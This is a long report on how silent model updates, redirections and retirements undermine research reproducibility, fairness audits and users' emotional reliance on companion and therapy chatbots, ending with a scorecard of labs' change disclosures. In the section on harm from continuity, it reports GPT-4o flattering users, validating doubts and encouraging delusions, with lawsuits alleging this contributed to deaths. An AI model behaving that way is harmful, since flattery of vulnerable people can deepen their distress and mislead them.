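Liu's opposite results with GPT-4o came from an experiment on how a judge's preferences shape another model's behaviour. A program chose among 11 prompt styles, such as "Derive from first principles", and each style's weight was its chance of selection. In each round, DeepSeek's chat model answered a task in the chosen style and again in a fixed step-by-step style, and GPT-4o picked the better answer. The program raised the chosen style's weight by 8% if it won and cut it by 4% if it lost, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1.

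Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The program trained for 30 rounds on visual tasks alone, which it received as text. Separately, it trained for 30 rounds on text tasks and then 30 on visual ones. The coupling coefficient compares the final weights:

coupling = (distance between the two sets of weights) / (length of the visual-only set)

With three styles, for example, visual training alone might end with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while text training followed by visual training might end with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The distance between the two sets of weights is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57, and the length of the first set is √(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.66, so the coupling, which is the distance divided by the length, is about 0.85. A coupling of 0 means that the final weights are the same with or without the text training.

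In May, eight runs gave couplings from 0.74 to 1.74, averaging 1.176. In June, Liu repeated the protocol with the same dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and all eight runs gave exactly 0. Liu called a silent model update the "only plausible explanation". The difference is too large to be due to chance, but ruling out chance doesn't identify the cause.

### Was it a silent update?

An update doesn't easily explain the exact zeros. Under Liu's published rule, every round changes a weight, whichever answer wins. Even if an updated GPT-4o had rejected the chosen style every time, the random selection of styles would have left the two sets of weights slightly different, with a coupling of roughly 0.1. The zeros suggest that the weights never changed. This could happen if calls to GPT-4o failed, or if the software couldn't read the replies and skipped those rounds.

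Liu's other results show a similar all-or-nothing pattern. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Judge | Runs | Runs at exactly 0 | Average of the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 8 | 0 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o, June | 8 | 8 | None |
| Qwen-plus | 30 | 25 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek, judging its own answers | 30 | 29 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, 27 June, through another service | 5 | 0 | 1.25 |

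If the judges simply had weaker preferences, one would expect many small values instead of exact zeros.

There are other signs of a fault. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the software recorded an accuracy of 0 and no preference for any style, and Liu excluded that result as a data artefact. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), an earlier paper on the same method, describes a Qwen-plus experiment that stopped after seven runs because the API account ran out of credit. Liu counted only the five runs with non-zero results as valid, but treated the zeros in June as a finding.

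The software may also differ from its description. Sixteen rounds under the published rule could raise one style's weight from 9% to at most 26%, but the earlier paper reports 48%. The argument from the exact zeros is therefore strong but not conclusive.

A change in how the model was served could also explain the results. Both batches reached GPT-4o through api2d, a proxy between Liu's software and OpenAI. The proxy could have supplied a different model or changed the format of the replies. On 27 June, Liu requested the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and strong coupling returned in all ten runs, five with the original learning rule and five with a variant. Liu took this as confirmation that the coupling was real. The result also weakens the case for an update, since OpenAI would have had to change the snapshot and then change it back, or change only what reached api2d.

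The most likely explanation is a failure in Liu's software or the connection. There is little evidence that an update by OpenAI was the cause. Checking whether GPT-4o's raw replies from June contained judgements, error messages or nothing could help settle the matter.

### Why a dated name is not enough

Besides changing how it serves a pinned snapshot, a provider can redirect the dated name itself, as Google did in 2025.

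Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on 4 April 2025. On 6 May, it announced in its changelog that this name would point to a newer version, 05-06. Kilpatrick (2025) confirmed the redirection that day in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post on Google's developer blog, and told developers that "no action is required". This advice was reasonable for developers who wanted the best available coding model, but not for researchers halfway through a set of measurements. On 26 June, Google redirected both dated names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro. A study that used the 03-25 name from April to July could have collected data from three models.

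Google announced the first redirection the day it happened and gave three weeks' notice of the second, from 05-06, so neither was silent. Some developers still missed the news. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, one developer wrote that their team was using 03-25, and another user replied that it had been unavailable for weeks, except on Google's Vertex service. A user in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) checked the version named in the raw response and found that Google was still serving the free 03-25 model a day after the announcement.

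The effect of a redirection depends on what a study measures. When Google redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash in October 2026, scores in a study of command-line work could have risen sharply, because the newer model scores 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the older one 81.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they score almost the same, at 45.4% and 45.7%, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

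Once a model is retired, researchers can no longer repeat a study on it. OpenAI will remove the snapshot in Liu's experiment and the GPT-4.1 snapshot that Facchini tested from its standard API on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but gives no price.

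An independent team may be unable to use a model even while it remains in service. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. In July it also deprecated the temperature setting, which many studies specify.

### Why fairness audits expire

A fairness audit tests whether a system treats comparable people differently, and organisations may rely on the result long afterwards. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. In November 2026, Facchini argued that such evidence can expire sooner when a provider controls the model.

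Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Each test of a model took 5,400 calls. The main measure was how much more a model invested, on average, in founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than in founders from less prestigious universities, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

For the same dated GPT-4.1 snapshot, the advantage for prestigious universities was 0.47 in September 2025 and 0.37 a year later. An advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical. A joint test of nine effects found a change that would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks after the second run gave an advantage of 0.38 for prestigious universities, so that result was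 stable over the shorter period. Facchini's software hadn't recorded which model answered in 2025, so the comparison relies on the saved code. Facchini is more cautious than Liu and claims only that the answers returned under that snapshot's name changed.

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available in the same way, so Facchini tested their successors. DeepSeek's older model had funded founders from prestigious universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the gap between the two groups' average amounts shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen.

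The advantage for prestigious universities appeared in all 16 tests of the original pitch. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, but that an audit's figures apply only to one model on one date. A general warning about the bias could therefore stay useful longer than a certificate giving its size. It is less clear how quickly the figures go out of date. Claude Fable 5.1's result rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, but Facchini repeated each test only once and couldn't tell a lasting change from normal variation. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data.

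According to Facchini, an audit should keep:

- the date, the model name requested and the name returned
- the provider's fingerprint of the serving system, if it supplies one
- the exact prompt and its hash, a short code that changes if the text does
- the outcome scale, currency and rounding rules

The auditor should also repeat the test after a retirement notice, a redirection or a changed fingerprint, instead of waiting for a fixed date. Another option is to audit a provider's successive models as a group. The findings of an ordinary audit can stay valid if the organisation runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

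### Making the work repeatable

Recording the model's name and the date takes almost no effort during a study, but recovering them later can be hard. Facchini used billing records as evidence for the identity of three of the 2025 models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough for the fourth. Records alone aren't enough, because Claude Fable 5.1's result changed while the returned name stayed the same.

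Researchers can detect such changes by rerunning a fixed control set at intervals and comparing any shift with a null test. Liu recommends a new baseline every month and at least two families of judge, and estimates that a basic check takes about 100 calls. At the average price in Liu's experiments, that would cost less than 20 cents. Checking answers by hand takes longer. Chishti and colleagues needed 75 to 125 answers per model for only 25 prompts. They also warn that researchers have no established way to set an alarm threshold that is loose enough to avoid false alarms but strict enough to catch real changes.

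Researchers can also protect a comparison through the order of the work. When a judge compares two systems over several weeks, mixing their answers in each session exposes both to the same changes in the judge. Facchini recommends a similar alternation for future audits. Mixing requires no extra calls, but the researcher must have both sets of answers ready at the start.

Researchers who save a model's raw outputs can correct mistakes after the model is gone. In Facchini's study, 251 replies broke the required format, and a fixed rule recovered all of them. In one model's test, the failures clustered among certain kinds of founder, so dropping those replies would have biased the result. Liu didn't save the final weights from GPT-4o's May runs, so couldn't calculate a second measure of coupling for that month. Text takes little storage, but researchers can't learn from saved replies how the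 model would have answered a new question.

Open weights offer the best chance of an exact repeat, if the researcher also keeps the software and settings. Liu estimated that running the experiment on Llama-3.1-70B would take 24 hours of GPU time and cost about $50. Using a copy hosted by someone else is less dependable, although some hosts, such as Replicate, identify each version by a hash of its contents. The main drawback may be that a result from Llama doesn't show how GPT-4o behaves, so a researcher who is studying ChatGPT itself can't avoid the problem by switching models.

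A researcher whose study depends on a model that is about to be retired can still run the old model and its replacement on the same sample. OpenAI gives businesses similar advice before they switch. In a labelling project, the researcher would have both models label the same several hundred posts and check a portion by hand. The researcher could then estimate how much of a later trend comes from the new model. For projects that use GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's standard API, the last day to do this is 13 January 2027.

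## Emotional support and companionship after an update

Some people talk to a chatbot every evening as a friend or partner, or use one to get through a period of anxiety. They use it for the conversation, so they have no manuscript or dataset to fall back on when its manner changes. People value a companion chatbot for the relationship itself, but they turn to a therapeutic one to relieve symptoms or learn ways of coping. Most of the research on updates concerns companions.

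Few people form a strong attachment to an AI system, but milder reliance is fairly common. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a US and UK survey in which people aged 25 to 34 were the group most likely to feel an emotional bond with an AI system, and under 10% of them did. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite a US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. They argue that this often starts by accident, during a practical task. For example, a novelist who mentions a recent divorce while revising a chapter about one may come to rely on the assistant for emotional support as well as editing.

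### Replika's change in February 2023

Replika is a companion app from the American company Luka. Subscribers could choose to treat their companion as a friend, partner or spouse, and could engage in erotic roleplay with it. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy, without warning users. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

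*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some free users, who had never had erotic roleplay, said their companion's personality had changed too. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companions, with erotic roleplay restored. They had waited about seven weeks. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app, according to the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

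The regulator's concern about minors was a good reason to change the app quickly. But its order covered only Italians' data, and Luka chose to extend the removal to adults in other countries and to give them no explanation.

### How close users felt to Replika

The first two of De Freitas and colleagues' five studies measured attachment. In the first, 101 people from Replika communities on Reddit rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close relative, for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three measures, and below only a close family member. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been more withdrawn than most people.

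In Study 2, 120 users imagined permanently losing Replika and six other things, and rated how much they would mourn each loss on a scale of 0 to 100. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app (both scored about 75), but they expected to mourn Replika more.

### Identity discontinuity

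De Freitas and colleagues explain users' reaction to the update through identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. People give more weight to changes in morality and personality than to changes in memory, including when the person is a relative with a neurodegenerative disease.

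If users recognize a chatbot more by how it treats them than by what it remembers, saved memories will do less to preserve a companion than to keep a novel consistent. After an update, a companion may remember an anniversary and the name of the user's dog but respond coldly to affection. The user may then feel that they are talking to a stranger, even though the stored facts are correct.

### What users posted after the updates

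For Study 3, the researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Reddit communities with "replika" in their names, covering January and February 2023. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. The communities averaged about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. The rise in negativity lasted nearly a month.

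Part of this increase came from people posting more overall, since the total number of posts quadrupled. The researchers therefore also compared the share of posts that were negative before and after 3 February 2023, and used the same weeks of 2022 to check for a seasonal pattern. The average daily share rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, so the estimated effect is 11 − (−1) = 12 points. After an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, the share fell by 4 points.

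Posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Many people were angry customers, and some may also have been grieving. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

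De Freitas and colleagues published a larger analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, comparing Replika's update with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. They studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reports these results:

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
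| Posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The last row counts words such as "depressed" and "can't cope" in posts by people who chose to write on Reddit, and it contains no diagnoses. Its percentages cover only posts that already expressed a loss of attachment, so the 15% figure is not the share of ChatGPT users, or even of those posting, who had mental health problems. De Freitas expects these users to react more strongly than the average person.

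The size of the rise for Replika is also uncertain. Based on the daily counts in the 2024 paper, about 25% of posts were negative before the update, compared with 13% in the newer paper. Both papers give about 38% afterwards. The two papers may have selected or classified posts differently.

The ChatGPT figures are harder to interpret because several things changed at once. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but users lost GPT-4o the day the new model arrived, and the software that chose between models broke. Some of the extra negative posts probably came from people annoyed that the update had disrupted their work. Most of the protest posts Lai studied did not express attachment to the model.

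### Experiments on going back and on improvements

Reddit posts can't show what would have happened if Luka had immediately let users return to the old version. In Study 4, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion the same or made it lose interest in deep conversation and reject them. Half of each group read that they could return to the original. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

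| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about a quarter when a companion had turned cold, but the score remained well above that for an unchanged companion. When the companion was unchanged, the option slightly increased mourning, and the researchers suggest that it made people suspect a hidden difference. Offering a rollback after a trivial update could therefore worry some users.

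Study 5 tested improvements on 302 companion users, again with imagined updates:

| Imagined update | Sense of a different companion | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better understanding of language and emotion | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Able to talk with thousands more people and love many of them | 57.2 | 40.0 |

Participants regarded both changes as technical improvements. Improving the companion's understanding made it seem noticeably different but caused little extra mourning, so people can notice a change without being very upset by it. The result for the third update is less informative about the effects of software changes, because participants were told that their companion was deeply in love with more than 600 other users. That would hurt many people even if the companion had always been that way.

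These experiments show cause and effect more clearly than the Reddit posts, but only for what people expect to feel. The mourning score came from two questions about an imagined event. It doesn't measure depression or show how someone would feel a month later.

### Hope of repair and designs for endings

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn studied how people respond to real losses. They gathered 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit communities and used a language model to find 86,551 that might be about the loss or disruption of a companion. They read about 800 posts, stopping when they found no new patterns.

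Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company's software. When an update made the companion cold, they could believe that the one they knew still existed behind the new restrictions. This gave them a reason to try to rescue it by changing prompts, reloading old chats or moving to another service.

People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to bring the companion back. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. People who regarded the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

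The posts can't establish that hope causes this cycle. The most attached users may be the least willing to accept that a companion has gone, and people who move on may stop posting. But the pattern is consistent with Study 4. A real option to go back can reduce grief, but an uncertain hope of going back, which was all Replika users had for seven weeks in 2023, can prolong it. If Luka had said early on whether the old companions would return, some users might have spent less time trying to recover them.

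Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major companion platform that had deliberately designed an ending. They propose four principles:

- The companion has a limited life from the start, so the user expects it to end.
- It encourages personal goals that involve other people, to keep the user from dwelling on the loss.
- It keeps role-play within limits and labels it as fiction.
- By the end, it has taught the user social skills that work without it.

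The researchers made sample screens to illustrate these principles but don't report testing whether the designs reduce distress. A planned ending also does little for someone who wanted a permanent companion.

Even when a platform announces an ending, people can be unable to save much. On 15 July 2026, at least two major Chinese platforms removed human-like characters that users had created. New rules on such services took effect that day. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes a graduate student who saw the notice on 3 July. The platform offered a way to move chat records to another app, but it didn't work for her because someone else had created the character. A restaurant owner in the same report knew the date but was too busy to think about saying goodbye. She was planning dinner with her companion when she learned from a message that the companion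 no longer existed.

*After the lights go out*, a study of Chinese social media posts about another announced shutdown, describes the notice period as time to save information and plan a move. That time is more useful when the provider's export tools work for every user.

### When an update interrupts therapy

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts. In April 2025, its maker emailed users that the app would close on 30 June. They had about two months to download their conversations, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), a newsletter from the health news site STAT, reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements.

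Woebot's users had far better notice than Replika's. A transcript could remind them of an exercise that had helped, but once Woebot closed, they could no longer turn to it during a panic attack. It is unclear how they fared after the closure.

Another company closed its mental health chatbot, Yara AI, because it thought continuing was unsafe. Co-founder Joe Braidwood concluded that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out to it, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025).

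Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, offer guidance for such interruptions. They cover both a complete shutdown and what they call "zombie AI", a service that is still available but has a very different personality or way of responding. They classify an interruption by whether the provider planned it and whether users had time to prepare:

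| | Users could prepare | Users could not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A closure with notice, such as Woebot's | A model update or safety change without warning |
| Unplanned | A security incident with brief notice | A sudden server failure or insolvency |

They recommend that a therapeutic service tell new users, before anyone becomes attached, that it may end, explain how that would happen and list other sources of help. If the closure is planned, the service should send repeated reminders and gradually reduce its support while users practise coping skills alone. People at higher risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, may need a longer transition and an earlier referral to human care.

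If there is no time for this, Kelly and colleagues recommend a short closing conversation to explain the reason, treat distress as normal and review what the user has learned. The user should also be able to export a coping plan and a list of crisis contacts. An assistant that has only changed its manner could do some of this too, such as telling a returning user that its model has changed and asking whether they want to go over their coping plan.

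The guidance draws on human therapy, where endings are usually a planned stage of treatment. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which clients felt better prepared when they and their counsellor agreed to stop, but disappointed and worried when the counsellor imposed the ending. A chatbot has no personal relationship with its user and no professional duty, so the comparison may not fully hold. Nobody has yet validated the framework. Symptoms that return after a service closes may reflect the loss of support, an ordinary relapse or a treatment whose benefits would have faded anyway.

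Clinical evidence is limited even for AI companions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) screened 977 records and found 14 suitable studies. These linked changes in companions to distress but could not establish cause, and the reports of anxiety or depression were mostly users' own descriptions rather than formal diagnoses. The review excluded clinical chatbots, so it does not cover people who lose a therapeutic service. It advises clinicians to consider a patient's grief over an AI companion alongside their loneliness and isolation.

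Psychologist Stephanie Johnson made a similar distinction between users when she spoke to Fortune before GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. She thought that emotionally healthy people might cope well, while others would be losing a support system and could grieve as they would for a friend (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This is one clinician's judgement, but it suggests that the same update could slightly annoy one person and give another a reason to seek help.

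### When continuity preserves harm

Keeping a companion model unchanged also preserves its faults. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family said in US Senate testimony, quoted by Shi and colleagues, that the chatbot presented itself as his closest confidant and claimed to know him better than his brother did. Lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's validating manner contributed to deaths and mental health crises.

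Testimony and lawsuits can't establish what caused a death, but there is independent evidence that GPT-4o could behave as the allegations describe. OpenAI withdrew one version because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. In Kirgis and colleagues' simulated conversations with vulnerable users, GPT-4o scored much higher for harmful behaviour than ChatGPT-5. Someone whose delusions GPT-4o encouraged might miss it badly and still be safer without it.

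Training may make this conflict more likely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically train models to win approval in short conversations, but people then use them for months. Warmth that appeals at first may not support well-being over time. If so, some of the qualities users most want to preserve may harm them.

Shi and colleagues propose limiting how much an assistant remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because familiarity speeds up attachment. This would deliberately make the assistant less consistent from one conversation to the next. The limit could frustrate a novelist who wants the assistant to remember a character's grief for months, if the software misclassified the character's feelings as the novelist's own.

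Research on AI companions and well-being has found mixed results. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which companions reduced loneliness. But Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit activity in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Their posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who did not use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions.

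Giving up AI can also help at least some users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and increased the time people spent with others. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people resumed using AI.

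Zhao and colleagues' experiment is weak support for removing a companion suddenly, because 84.4% of participants used AI mainly for productivity and everyone had agreed to a break of known length. A gradual reduction may be more realistic for heavy users. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a 45-year-old woman who considers herself married to a companion on ChatGPT and is trying, with a human therapist, to cut their time together from 15 hours a day to eight.

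Kelly and colleagues point to a professional rule that deals with both risks. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should end therapy that is harming the client but, where possible, first prepare the client and suggest other sources of help. A company that finds its model encouraging delusions can't responsibly delay correcting it to give users time to say goodbye, but it can tell them what has changed and direct those who relied on the model to human support.

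## What labs tell users about changes

Users can prepare for a change to an assistant, or later trace a problem to it, only if the provider publishes what changed and when. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall compared what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose after launch.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The Silent Updates Scorecard rates each developer on 29 questions about model names, changelogs, chat apps, retirement, safety evaluations, repeatable results and outside monitoring. One rater scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 using public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. The second author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how often two raters would agree. When all nine companies scored zero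 on a question, the researchers searched documentation and archived pages for a counterexample before accepting the result.

The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta had the fewest points (8) and OpenAI the most (23). Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because Cohere has no comparable chat app and two of the questions did not apply to it.

| What the developer does | How many do it |
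|---|---|
| Gives models names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a way to pin an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chat app is running | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

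Fewer than half of the changelogs describe changes in the behaviour of individual models as well as new releases. The paper gives the number as four in its text but three in the score beside it.

A high total doesn't mean a company's models change less often or that app users are well informed. OpenAI earned points for its retirement policy and safety figures, which do little to help a novelist who wants to know whether ChatGPT is running the same model as last week. Only Mistral includes changes to its chat app in its developer changelog.

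The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on a much wider range of disclosures, reached a similar conclusion. According to Abraham and Bucknall, it found that disclosure after release was one of the industry's weakest areas.

### Matching a model to its safety report

Labs publish a great deal about safety when they launch a model. Seven of the nine developers give numerical results, and six compare new versions with old ones. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 200 pages. But outsiders can't confirm that the model answering their messages is the one the lab tested.

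OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers access GPT-5 through dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to providing this information. It says it ran its Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

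Even an exact name would not prove that users are getting the model that was evaluated, because the name in an API response is a label chosen by the provider. Outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match those in the evaluation. Suppose a report shows that a new model rarely flatters users, but a novelist finds that it praises every chapter. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the tests missed the flattery or the provider has changed the model since.

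### What two hosting companies already disclose

Replicate, which hosts models for developers, identifies each version of a model by a content hash and keeps older versions available. A researcher who records the hash in March can request the same version in October.

Together AI's precision notices use labels such as MXFP4 (a 4-bit format), FP8 and BF16. A developer who sees the label change from BF16 to FP8 knows the host now rounds the weights more coarsely, and can rerun any tests that matter.

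Abraham and Bucknall argue that these examples show other companies could disclose more. The argument is strongest for precision, since a host has to know the format to run the model. A lab could also publish a hash of its secret weights without revealing them, but this would be less informative. The hash would show that a file had changed but not whether the change mattered, and it wouldn't reflect a new filter unless it covered the filter too. Users would also have to trust that the server was running the hashed files.

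### Terms that may discourage outside tests

Independent testing could make up for some of the missing disclosure, but the terms of service at six of the nine developers may discourage it. Cohere's terms forbid access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competitive use in broader language, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking.

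They point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between direct competitors, so it is weak evidence of how a lab would treat a university. Researchers have also continued to publish tests of commercial models. One of the changes Chauvin and colleagues detected was at Together AI, whose terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

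The terms are probably a bigger problem for long-term monitoring than for a single test. A monitor has to keep its account for months, and a small auditing firm may not want to risk losing access over an ambiguous clause.

### One month of release notes

Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs cover new models and prices in more detail than changes to models people already use. The October 2026 notes largely fit this pattern.

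From 1 to 30 October, OpenAI published 19 entries in its ChatGPT release notes, most of them about features such as shopping, payments and locked chats. Four were about models, and three of those introduced a new model or version. The fourth, on 16 October, described changes to the existing GPT-6 Pro, which became faster, better at using tools and able to divide a task among several agents. The entry named the model and gave a date, but it did not identify a snapshot or mention whether the model's writing had changed.

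A launch note can also announce a change to something people already use. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and mentioned near the end of the note that some subscribers might now see Terra instead of GPT-6.1 Sol in one of ChatGPT Work's default presets. Someone who had relied on that preset for weeks could easily skip a note about a new model and miss the explanation.

OpenAI gave little or no warning of the month's largest change, the arrival of GPT-6 in the chat tab on 7 October. Paying users began to receive it that day. The rollout to free users started the next day, so those who read the entry at once had one day's notice.

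Anthropic keeps separate notes for app users and developers. Its *Release notes* (2026), which cover the Claude app, have only three entries for October: a new small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, some API credits and a new app. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), written for developers, have entries on 15 days that month and are far more detailed. For instance, they list requests that worked with Haiku 4.5 but can fail with Haiku 5.5, and include a change to one agent tool, which will now open only web addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of a session.

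App users learned that Haiku 5.5 was Anthropic's cheapest, fastest and most capable small model, but not how its prose differed from its predecessor's. Neither set of notes has an October entry about the tone or refusals of an existing Claude model. Anthropic seems most careful to document changes that would make a customer's program fail, which duller narration would not do.

One of the developer notes, from 3 November, does concern the text that existing models produce. It states that the output of Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Text watermarks usually work by slightly altering word choice. Anthropic warns that some sampling settings can prevent the watermark on Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that this one works similarly. If so, adding it would change a pinned model's wording without changing its weights, though perhaps not enough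 for a reader to notice.

Google's clearest example in October came when it redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a new model. Google published benchmark scores for the old and new models, but these would not have helped a novelist who wanted to know how the new model wrote dialogue.

Labs also publish changes to the rules they want their models to follow. On 18 August, OpenAI announced an update to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The update clarified how models should respond to false assumptions in a question and relate to teenagers, but the announcement didn't name any model that had changed as a result. A user who found ChatGPT more argumentative that week would not have known whether the new rules were the reason.

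October's notes can't show how many changes the labs left out, because the lack of an entry about tone, for example, may mean that the tone didn't change. Only outside monitoring throughout the month could have measured the omissions.

### How much notice labs give before retirement

Labs give more precise information when they withdraw a model from the API, because customers' programs that use it will then stop working. App users often get less notice, and sometimes none.

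| Lab | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promises at least six months for generally available models, with exceptions for safety and compliance; gave three for its GPT-4.1 snapshot | Generally 90 days after a successor arrives; gave 30 for GPT-4.5 |
| Anthropic | Promises at least 60 days for publicly released models; its last five announcements gave 60 to 62 | Its API promise does not cover the app; the app's notes gave no advance warning for Opus 4 and 4.1 |
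| Google | In 2025, gave three weeks before redirecting one preview model and no notice for another | Does not disclose which snapshot is running, so users may not know when it is withdrawn |

OpenAI promises the longest period but has not always kept to it. It usually gives ChatGPT users 90 days, but in early 2026, for example, it gave GPT-4o users only 15. Google's two examples were preview models, which customers should expect to be less stable than finished products.

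Anthropic has kept its shorter promise in all ten announcements listed in its *Model deprecations*, but it has given less notice over time. It gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 and 114 days for Sonnet 3.7. Every announcement since December 2025 has given notice within two days of the minimum. For example, it announced Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026, 61 days before the retirement date of 30 November.

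Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for most current models, usually one year after launch. Few other disclosures are as useful for planning a long project. For Claude Fable 5.2, the date is 9 November 2027, so a novelist who began a seven-month book with that snapshot through the API in December 2026 could reasonably expect to finish before Anthropic retired it.

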